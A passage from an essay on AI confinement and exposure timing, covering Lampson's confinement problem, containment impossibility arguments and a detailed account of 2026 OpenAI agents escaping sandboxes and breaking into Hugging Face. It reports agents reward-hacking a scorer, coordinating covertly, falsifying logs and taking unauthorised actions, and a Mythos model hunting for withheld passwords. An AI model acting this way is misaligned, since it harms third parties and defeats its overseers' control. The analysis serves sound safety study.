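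The inventory is useful only if it is complete, and computer scientists have doubted for fifty years that anyone can be sure it is. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but it might still pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

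He divided the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can write something that an outsider reads later. Legitimate channels are the program's intended outputs. Covert channels are things never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed, which other users can notice.

Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill. The program's owner has to see it to collect payment, so the customer cannot block it, and the program could encode private data in the amount. A rigid format for bills reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so ten bits are still enough to pick out one item from a list of 1,024. The code and summary that a coding agent delivers can hold far more, and the company cannot reduce them to a rigid format without losing the work it asked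 for. Secrecy is also not the only concern with an agent, because its output may be code that does something when it runs.

The simplest rule for confinement is total isolation, under which the program calls no other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His alternative lets a confined program call others that are either trusted or also confined. Applying this rule to the coding agent lengthens the inventory, because the second agent, which reviews the code, also needs confinement unless the company has good reason to trust it. The same goes for everything the second agent calls.

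Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between uses. A company that trains its next model on records of the agent's work breaks that rule, because training carries information from one run into later ones.

Some part of the system has to enforce all this, and the customer has to trust that part to block every channel. Lampson argued that this was possible in principle, but he doubted there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Closing the covert channels completely may also take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, limiting how much information those channels can carry takes fewer.

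Capping outgoing traffic gives some protection to model weights, because the file is so large. A model with 122 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 122 gigabytes. Someone could copy it out over a connection of one gigabit per second in about 16 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, copying takes 11 days, during which someone may notice. The cap gives almost no protection to a password, because a few bytes can be sent almost instantly even at that speed.

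### An AI that only answers questions

Another way to narrow an AI's outputs is to give it no tools and let it only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) call such a system an Oracle AI and examine ways of controlling it. They find considerable difficulties even with this design, and conclude that an Oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

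Isolation is hard to guarantee partly because a person reads the AI's answers and may act on them. An AI without any network connection could still persuade its operator to do something harmful, or to give it more access. In support of this, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites an informal role-play by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. The experiment shows that people who have agreed to say no can change their minds, but it provides little evidence of how often an operator would give in to a real system.

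Alfonseca and colleagues also mention a stricter proposal, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to let the AI answer only yes or no. Each answer carries one bit, though twenty answers can still encode any one of more than a million messages. The AI would find it much harder to persuade an operator, but it could no longer write the program the company wanted.

### Why no procedure can vet every program

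If some outputs must leave the sandbox, the company would like to check first that they are harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no method can do this for every program. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can determine this correctly in every case.

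If someone had a procedure that could predict whether any program will eventually stop, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure can't work for every program.

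Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm as follows:

1. Suppose that a procedure named Harm exists. Given any program *R* and any input *D*, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and run *T* in isolation from the outside world, so that *T* itself cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever stops, carries out some act that is certain to harm people.
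4. HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops, and harms no one if *T* runs for ever.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", *T* stops on *I*, and if the answer is "harmless", it never does.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Since this is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, could run any program and could receive any input, because its input is the state of the world. They also assume it can do at least one harmful thing. Deciding whether such a machine will cause harm is then at least as hard as deciding it for programs in general, and they conclude that containment is "incomputable".

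Alfonseca and colleagues concede that the practical implications are milder than this. Engineers handle other unsolvable problems by accepting approximate answers, with an error rate that can be as small as they like but not zero. People already run billions of programs on connected computers without proof that any of them is safe. The researchers doubt, however, that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

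The theorem also relies on an unusually demanding definition of containment. A control strategy must block the machine whenever harm is predictable and allow it to act otherwise. A guard that blocks everything, or that allows only a short list of checked programs, could prevent harm but does not meet this definition, because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem rules out a method that never wrongly allows or blocks an action, but a company that mainly wants to prevent disasters can tolerate many false alarms.

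### Isolating a machine without predicting the program

Engineers have to judge only the programs they are working with, not every possible program. This is the central point of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. A program that prints one sentence and stops is predictable, whatever the theorem implies about programs in general. Likewise, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Specialists have even proved that a whole operating system meets its specification.

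Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They wrote that such proofs work for restricted programs and inputs, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER answered that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

An example from the original paper partly supports CSER. It concerns busy beavers, the tiny programs that write the most symbols before they stop. In 2021 nobody had settled the case of machines with five internal states, because about 40 of them seemed to run for ever and no one could prove it. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Particular cases can therefore be solved even where no general method exists, but this one took decades, and the programs were far smaller than an AI model.

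CSER's design advice does not fit coding agents very well, because their job is to write and run new programs. For them, the better reply is that a computer with no network connection cannot send anything over a network, whatever it is running. Engineers can establish this by inspecting the connections, without understanding the program. The proof itself relies on such isolation, because its second step assumes that *T* can run without affecting the outside world, although nobody knows what *T* will do. Alfonseca and colleagues also introduce their question by imagining a perfectly contained AI that experts test to decide whether to let it out. They show that no general method can make that decision infallibly.

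Isolation therefore resembles a drug trial's safeguards in that it limits harm without a forecast. But it covers only the routes that engineers have cut, and Lampson's doubts about finding them all still apply. It also ends when someone carries the agent's code out of the room and runs it elsewhere. The company's safety then depends on what the code does, so the company must again judge that particular program.

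### What isolation costs

A company would have little reason to run an agent if it never used anything the agent produced. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly observe that the most secure arrangement for a superintelligence could make it useless. Developers therefore give an agent the outside access its work requires and try to imitate the rest of the world inside the sandbox.

Such imitations can be elaborate. For ROME, the researchers built a shopping site from real product catalogues, along with simulated file and billing systems, and used other models to simulate the customers. When they chose tasks for reinforcement learning, they dropped those that relied on unstable outside services because the results were unreliable. The agent may therefore have had little need for the outgoing connections it used, and blocking them might have done the project little harm. But an agent that has to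 install current software, look up a newly reported fault or deal with a supplier's website needs either the real service or a copy that someone keeps up to date.

Testing whether an agent could escape is even harder to do in isolation. An imitation network has the weaknesses its builders thought of, and often fewer defences than a company's real network. An agent that escapes may have done so only because the imitation was too easy, and one that fails might still have escaped the real system by a route the imitation lacks. AISI warns that even a perfect score on its self-replication tests would not prove that a model could replicate in practice. A realistic test would need well-defended systems, and most of those belong to people who have not agreed to take part.

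For one experiment, Air and colleagues rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and set up the targets themselves. From a single prompt, a Qwen model copied itself from server to server three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. The model attacked only computers rented for the experiment, but it did so over real long-distance connections.

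Even when researchers own the target computers, an agent may contact other systems. In other runs, the researchers connected two simulated computers by what they call an isolated network and expected the agent to copy the model's weights from one to the other. Some agents instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models on a public website, though nobody had suggested it. The download was harmless, but it shows that the agents could reach the public internet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

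## Deciding when the first exposure happens

OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, according to the California broadcaster KQED. If a model's exposure began at release, that one would have harmed another company before its first exposure. A drug trial volunteer's exposure starts with the infusion, but an AI model has no such obvious moment, so an assessor has to look for it in training, testing, internal use and release.

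### What a model can act on at each stage

Training usually begins with a phase in which the model only predicts text. It cannot act on anything yet, although its weights may already be worth stealing. The model begins to act when developers start reinforcement learning on tasks that need tools. It then runs code repeatedly, as ROME did when it started mining cryptocurrency. People can read only a little of what happens. Anthropic used software to screen a large part of these training records for its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and behaviour). AI may do some of the monitoring too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training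 of new Codex versions. During reinforcement learning, the model's own safeguards are unfinished because it is still learning to refuse harmful requests.

Developers start testing a model before training ends, using saved copies called snapshots. During a test, the model can act on anything in the sandbox and anything outside it that the sandbox fails to block. The developer's evaluators review the results, sometimes with help from government bodies or outside specialists. Evaluators may also test a "helpful-only" version, which has its safeguards switched off and complies with any request, because refusals would hide what the model can do. As a result, some of the most dangerous tests involve the least restrained version.

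Internal use can give an AI system much wider access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes systems that may read a company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. The company monitors all this itself. Outsiders see almost nothing, because customers, journalists and rival firms aren't using the system. An internal model may also change continually, without numbered versions, so last month's assessment may describe a rather different system.

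How far companies go is hard to establish. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, acknowledge that parts of their account are speculative and that there is no public evidence of which tools and permissions internal models have. They suspect that safeguards are weaker for internal use, because safeguards often make a model less capable and a company risks less damage to its reputation when only its own staff use the model. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how long their agents work without human steering and what share of the changes to their training software a human expert reviews, which would give an assessor more information than a general assurance of oversight.

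At release, the developer normally adds content filters, usage limits and logged access through a narrow interface, on top of the model's training to refuse. Many more people are also watching the model. It can act on whatever customers connect it to, but it usually has no access to the developer's own code or training runs. Safeguards therefore tend to be strongest at this last stage, after the model has had its most privileged access.

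### How long models stay inside the company

Stix and colleagues collected the few published cases of long internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank IAPS, added more recent ones.

| Model | Time inside the company first |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months |
| Voice Engine, which imitates voices | More than a year |
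| GPT-5 | At least three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least six weeks |

Delaney and colleagues think the gap has shortened since GPT-4. The GPT-5 figure is weak support because it covers only the time outside testers had the model, and OpenAI may have been using it for longer. The Mythos figure runs from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got the model, to its announcement on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive computer security work.

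Some models stay inside the company much longer, or permanently. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the leading mathematics competition and was still months from release. Google trained a coding assistant on its own private data, and only its employees use it. The company Safe Superintelligence plans to make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that everything it builds before that will probably remain private. If safety checks start at release, models that are never released don't get any.

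Developers also have a commercial reason to do more of this. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer as a private tool than as a product, because selling it would give competitors the same help.

### The case against starting at release

It is common to treat release as the starting point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for instance, describes deployment decisions as concerning "the act of releasing AI systems", though laws differ on the definition. Kwon and Casper trace this habit to the regulation of ordinary products, which assumes that products are developed first and used later, and that the risk comes from use by outsiders. They point out that drug regulation is an exception, because companies have to submit trial protocols to the authorities before testing and results as they go. Releasing an AI system is like putting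 a drug on sale, and by then hundreds or thousands of people may already have taken the drug in trials.

METR argued in January 2025 that a test just before release cannot prevent some harms. It worried about theft, employees secretly misusing a powerful model, and agents pursuing goals nobody gave them while the company was using or even training them. At a minimum, it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Stix and colleagues added in April 2025 that developers may discover what an internal model can do only by using it, so they might not find its faults until they had built it into their daily work.

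Delaney and colleagues made a similar case a year later. Internal models are usually more advanced than public ones, and they can have access to the security controls and safety tests meant to restrain them. As agents take over more of the research, they may work faster than people can supervise them.

Anthropic had some evidence about how Mythos Preview behaved before staff began using it in internal agent tools. Anthropic had previously allowed internal use as soon as a snapshot did well enough in the evaluations run during training. Mythos Preview seemed so capable that Anthropic kept it out of those tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of checks. The team replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for signs of sandbagging and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and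 recommended allowing internal use.

A few dozen significant incidents occurred during internal use afterwards, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down all the similar evaluations that colleagues were running, despite warnings to be careful. In other cases it searched the computer's memory for passwords that Anthropic had withheld, and sometimes found them. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was taking reckless shortcuts and had no hidden aim. But the company admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first allowed internal use, and that the 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour.

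The reasons it gives would apply to almost any short review. Its automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions, and a small test group could not supply the variety of a whole company's work. Rare behaviour also takes a lot of searching. According to Anthropic, early versions broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Suppose the rate was exactly one in 100,000. The chance that 10,000 test conversations include at least one such case is

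1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 10%

A million interactions with staff would contain about ten cases. Widespread internal use is therefore a far better test than the review, but by then the model is already working on the company's systems.

### The attempt that nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), put the decisive moment somewhere else again. In the book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide AI development into two periods. Before, no AI is powerful enough to kill its makers or to resist correction. After, at least one is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

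1. In the first period, developers survive a failed test and can learn from it.
2. In the second, a bad enough failure leaves nobody able to try again.
3. Developers therefore have to find their safety methods in the first period and rely on them in the second.
4. The two periods differ in the respect that matters most, because only in the second does the AI have a real opportunity to take control.
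5. Good behaviour in the first period is then weak evidence about the second.

They compare this to testing whether a colleague named Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. They think a fake opportunity does not solve the problem, because an AI that falls for it is less capable than the one developers are worried about. The monkey tests of TGN1412 were misleading for a similar reason, because the monkeys could not have shown the harm.

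After developers switch on a powerful AI, monitoring and shutdown controls help them correct it only as long as the AI cannot disable those controls. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), gives the example of the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which could receive new software by radio. In 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, because the error had cut off the radio link they needed to fix it.

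The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts part of this. His *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) defines the first critical try as the first point at which an AI, or a set of AIs, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. People may not notice when that point arrives. But he thinks they should try to keep any single AI from ever reaching it, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. They can also learn from smaller failures, such as catching an AI in a failed attempt. The moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough in similar conditions with less at stake. Readers replying to *Irretrievability* quote another critic, Sam Marks, who expects that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it.

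Yudkowsky doesn't deny that early tests teach something, but he questions whether they teach enough. We can't settle that for AI by looking at a space probe or a moon landing. A review in Lawfare lists how difficult alignment is and whether a hostile AI would win among the questions the book leaves open.

The point about timing holds even if the danger is small. Whether an AI could overpower its developers depends on its abilities and on what it can access, and it might be able to do so months before a launch or long after one. The same reasoning applies to harms well short of extinction. For example, a developer cannot take back a copy of the weights once someone else has it, so the developer may have only one chance to protect them.

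### What release adds

METR grants that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as strangers using a model for cybercrime, and calls it probably necessary. Release brings many more users, some of whom will want to do harm, and a wider variety of situations. If a fault appears once in 100,000 interactions, a million interactions inside the company would produce about ten cases, and a billion after release would produce about 10,000.

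Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview fits this view. The company kept using the model internally despite the incidents, but did not put it on general sale, because attackers could have used its ability to find unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. When only employees use a model, managers can identify the users and stop its use without breaking any customer's product. The months before release can also serve as what AI Frontiers calls an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to repair flaws before attackers have anything similar.

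The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, regarding AI as a "normal technology" whose effects depend on how people take it up. In the summary by Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, someone invents a new model, someone else turns it into a useful product, and only then does the product spread through society. That last step is slow, which gives institutions time to respond. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to cope with unforeseen harms, over trying to predict or prevent every harm.

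This account works well for harms that depend on adoption, such as a bad medical chatbot that does little damage until hospitals rely on it. It works less well for an agent with a network connection. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's unreleased model to be harmed by it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, themselves treat the break-in as the most prominent of several such incidents. Adoption can also be very quick inside an AI company. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview widely within weeks, and Kwon and Casper cite its chief executive as saying that AI was writing about 90% of the company's internal code.

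### A test for the first exposure

A usable test has to work for an agent that gets onto a network during training and also for a model that is dangerous mainly in the hands of strangers. It should start from particular harms. For each one, the assessor estimates the date from which the model might be able to cause it, and the date from which the model has a route by which to do so. Exposure begins when the two first coincide. If the route stays open once it exists, that means

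first exposure = the later of (capability date, route date)

The earliest result for any serious harm is the model's first risky exposure.

It is hard to find out when a model gained an ability or when a hole opened in its sandbox. The model gains the ability at some point between the last test it fails and the first one it passes, so a cautious assessor uses the date of the last failure. Even that date may be too late if the model deliberately underperformed or the testers gave it poor tools. A hole in the sandbox counts from the day it opened, even if nobody knew about it.

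Delaney and colleagues ask developers to assess a model's means, motive and opportunity. The test for first exposure uses means and opportunity but not the model's motive, because good intentions make harm less likely without delaying the exposure. Similarly, a volunteer is exposed to a drug even if it turns out to be harmless. Human motives do matter when the danger is misuse, because the route to harm is then through people who have access to the model and might want to do harm.

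Take an imaginary coding agent with the following history, in weeks from the start of training:

| Week | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Training with tools begins, in a sandbox with an internet connection for software downloads |
| 8 | A snapshot fails to break into a practice server |
| 12 | A later snapshot succeeds |
| 14 | Staff start using the agent, with internet access and permission to change the company's code |
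| 26 | The company releases it |

Suppose the harm is breaking into another company's computers, and the sandbox's connection can reach them. The route has existed since week 4. The ability may have appeared at any time after week 8, so the assessor should count exposure from week 8, when the agent was still in training and release was 18 weeks away. A review in week 13, just before internal use, would be five weeks late. If the engineers had removed the connection and stored approved software inside the sandbox, exposure to this harm would have begun in week 14, and the review would have come in time.

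The other imaginary system copies a person's voice from a short recording. It has no tools and produces only sound files. By week 10 it can fool the person's relatives, and 40 employees start trying it out. The company releases it in week 60. The harm is telephone fraud, and the route to it is a user who wants to commit it. One of the 40 employees might, so strictly speaking exposure begins in week 10. But the company knows who they are, records every file they make and can withdraw their access the same day. From week 60 anybody with an account can use the system, so for large-scale fraud exposure begins at release. If thieves took the weights in week 30, strangers could use the system 30 weeks before release, and the assessor would have to move the date to week 30.

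## A worked case: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Two long accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report gives the time of many events to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses the agents' own records to reconstruct what they did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

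### The first ways out, in May

Most of the sandboxes involved had no direct connection to the internet. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI ran Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, inside its research network to fetch software packages from the internet and pass them to the sandboxes. Many of the sandboxes shared the same password for Artifactory. In Lampson's terms, OpenAI treated Artifactory as a trusted program, but it had flaws that nobody yet knew about.

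On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept looking for a way and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but the attempt happened to leave a file there. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found notes like this on 13 May and began writing their own, although they were all supposed to be working alone.

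By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, partly thanks to tips on the message board. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and several cases of forbidden internet access.

Also on 26 May, agents on an unrelated project with a supervised web connection found six publicly exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. They used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the break-in, which happened more than six weeks later.

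### An alarm in June and a restart in July

The next warning came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The following day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

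It went on for another week, until the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that the agents had taken over Artifactory. They shut it down, withdrew the shared password and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. A rebuilt copy went into service on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

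According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at this point, or did not grasp its significance. On-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, but presumably nobody passed this on. The restart was therefore based on the narrow diagnosis that Artifactory had a flaw and engineers had fixed it.

Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages but not what the agents had learned. OpenAI had trained the main research model during the weeks when both the message board and internet access were available. That training acted as memory between runs, which Lampson's rules forbid.

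### From the sandbox to Hugging Face's servers

From 7 July, OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were back on the internet, using different flaws in Artifactory that nobody had known about. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started about three hours before.

That evening, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting on it. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the agents running, making up 6% if OpenAI had launched 20,000 and less if it had launched more.

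On 9 July, agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return confidential data, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. At 16:07 that day, an agent ran the first command of its own on one of Hugging Face's servers.

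Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began.

The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. It cannot have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI had not noticed it yet. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

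### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous AI system was behind them, but it did not know which model it was, or whose. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. It reported the break-in to the police and began replacing credentials as a precaution. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, safety filters blocked their requests, so they used an openly available Chinese model instead.

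On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alarm went off at 12:03 on 19 July. It was triggered by unusual activity on OpenAI's research network, which the agents had turned back to, rather than by the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took control of one of the computers that ran Artifactory. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) made its part in the attack public on 21 July.

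| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the alarm of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to get out during training and fails | 72 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and one team notices | 54 |
| 27 June | Responders find the message board and let the test continue | 22 |
| 4 July | Artifactory crashes | 15 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 12 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 11 |
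| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 8 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 3 |

For eight days, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked another company. For most of the 54 days, somebody at OpenAI knew that agents were getting out, but the company did not fully act on it. Better sensors would have helped with the first failure but done little for the second, since an employee had already seen the warning.

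The test for first exposure also gives an early date here. The route to the internet existed by 26 May at the latest, and the flaw behind it existed before anyone used it. Nobody has published a test from that spring showing that the agents could not yet break into a company. A cautious assessor would therefore count exposure from May, when the main model was still in training and about two months before Hugging Face noticed anything.

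Outsiders learned of the May and June warnings only in August. In its July statement, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" and mentioned nothing that happened before the test, although it described its findings as preliminary. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

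### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

An ExploitGym task gives the agent software with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, which proves that it got in. In July OpenAI said the break-in was an attempt to steal test solutions. This was reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, but the agents' records show a stranger version of it.

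Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have scored full marks by submitting these flags, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they were obtained. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent obtained the flag through the intended flaw. They believed OpenAI's test included this check, so they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate.

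The agents were interested in Hugging Face mainly because they might learn there how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their main motive. It found that about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' work. The two motives overlap, and the researchers did not check the classifications closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) largely agrees with Wijk and colleagues, and says that the whole effort did not raise the agents' scores.

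OpenAI traced this behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward for it, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

Persistence made things worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

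(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI had trained the main model to keep working for a long time, and it gave some agents far larger budgets than its customers get. Agents that could work longer were more likely to end up on the board. ExploitGym's creators think that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. If they are right, models must have solved at least 70 or so of those by some unintended route, and the test had been rewarding shortcuts for a while.

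The agents also took on one another's aims. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams using an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents ended their own test runs early, giving up any chance of passing, because the rest might learn something about the scorer from the result.

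Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and the group dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset after one agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

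The last cause was OpenAI's decision to run the test without the filters that normally block hacking requests, and without the instructions that help keep its commercial products within bounds. It did this to measure the most that its models could do. It also wasn't running the software that watches models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, though it later concluded that the current version of that software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Such a test can keep monitoring on even though the filters must be off, because monitoring need not change the agent's score.

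I would not single out any one of these causes as the explanation.

Reward hacking is common in today's models and usually goes no further than looking up an answer. In this case, an impossible task kept the agents searching, a shared service let them find each other, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them.

### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. The company agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour and limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The early signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the quality of its safeguards and its handling of the incident were out of scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the 54-day delay, though the figure reflects badly on the company, which is some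 reason to believe it.

The repeat visits mattered because the early records were incomplete. By the second visit, the investigators had records from about 285 agents, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. To check it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They estimate that the final set of about 1,300 records covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

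No one could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack and responsible for roughly 5% of the activity. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

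The records were not wholly reliable. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of them, about 7%. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious trials aimed at the automated scorer, and the investigators might have missed more skilful ones.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

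They could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can test whether it would have behaved the same way with solvable tasks or without a message board. The explanation of how training produced the behaviour also comes from OpenAI.

Some readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought the restrictions were severe. One replied that OpenAI had at least invited the investigators back twice. METR has since called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

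### A security failure or a warning shot

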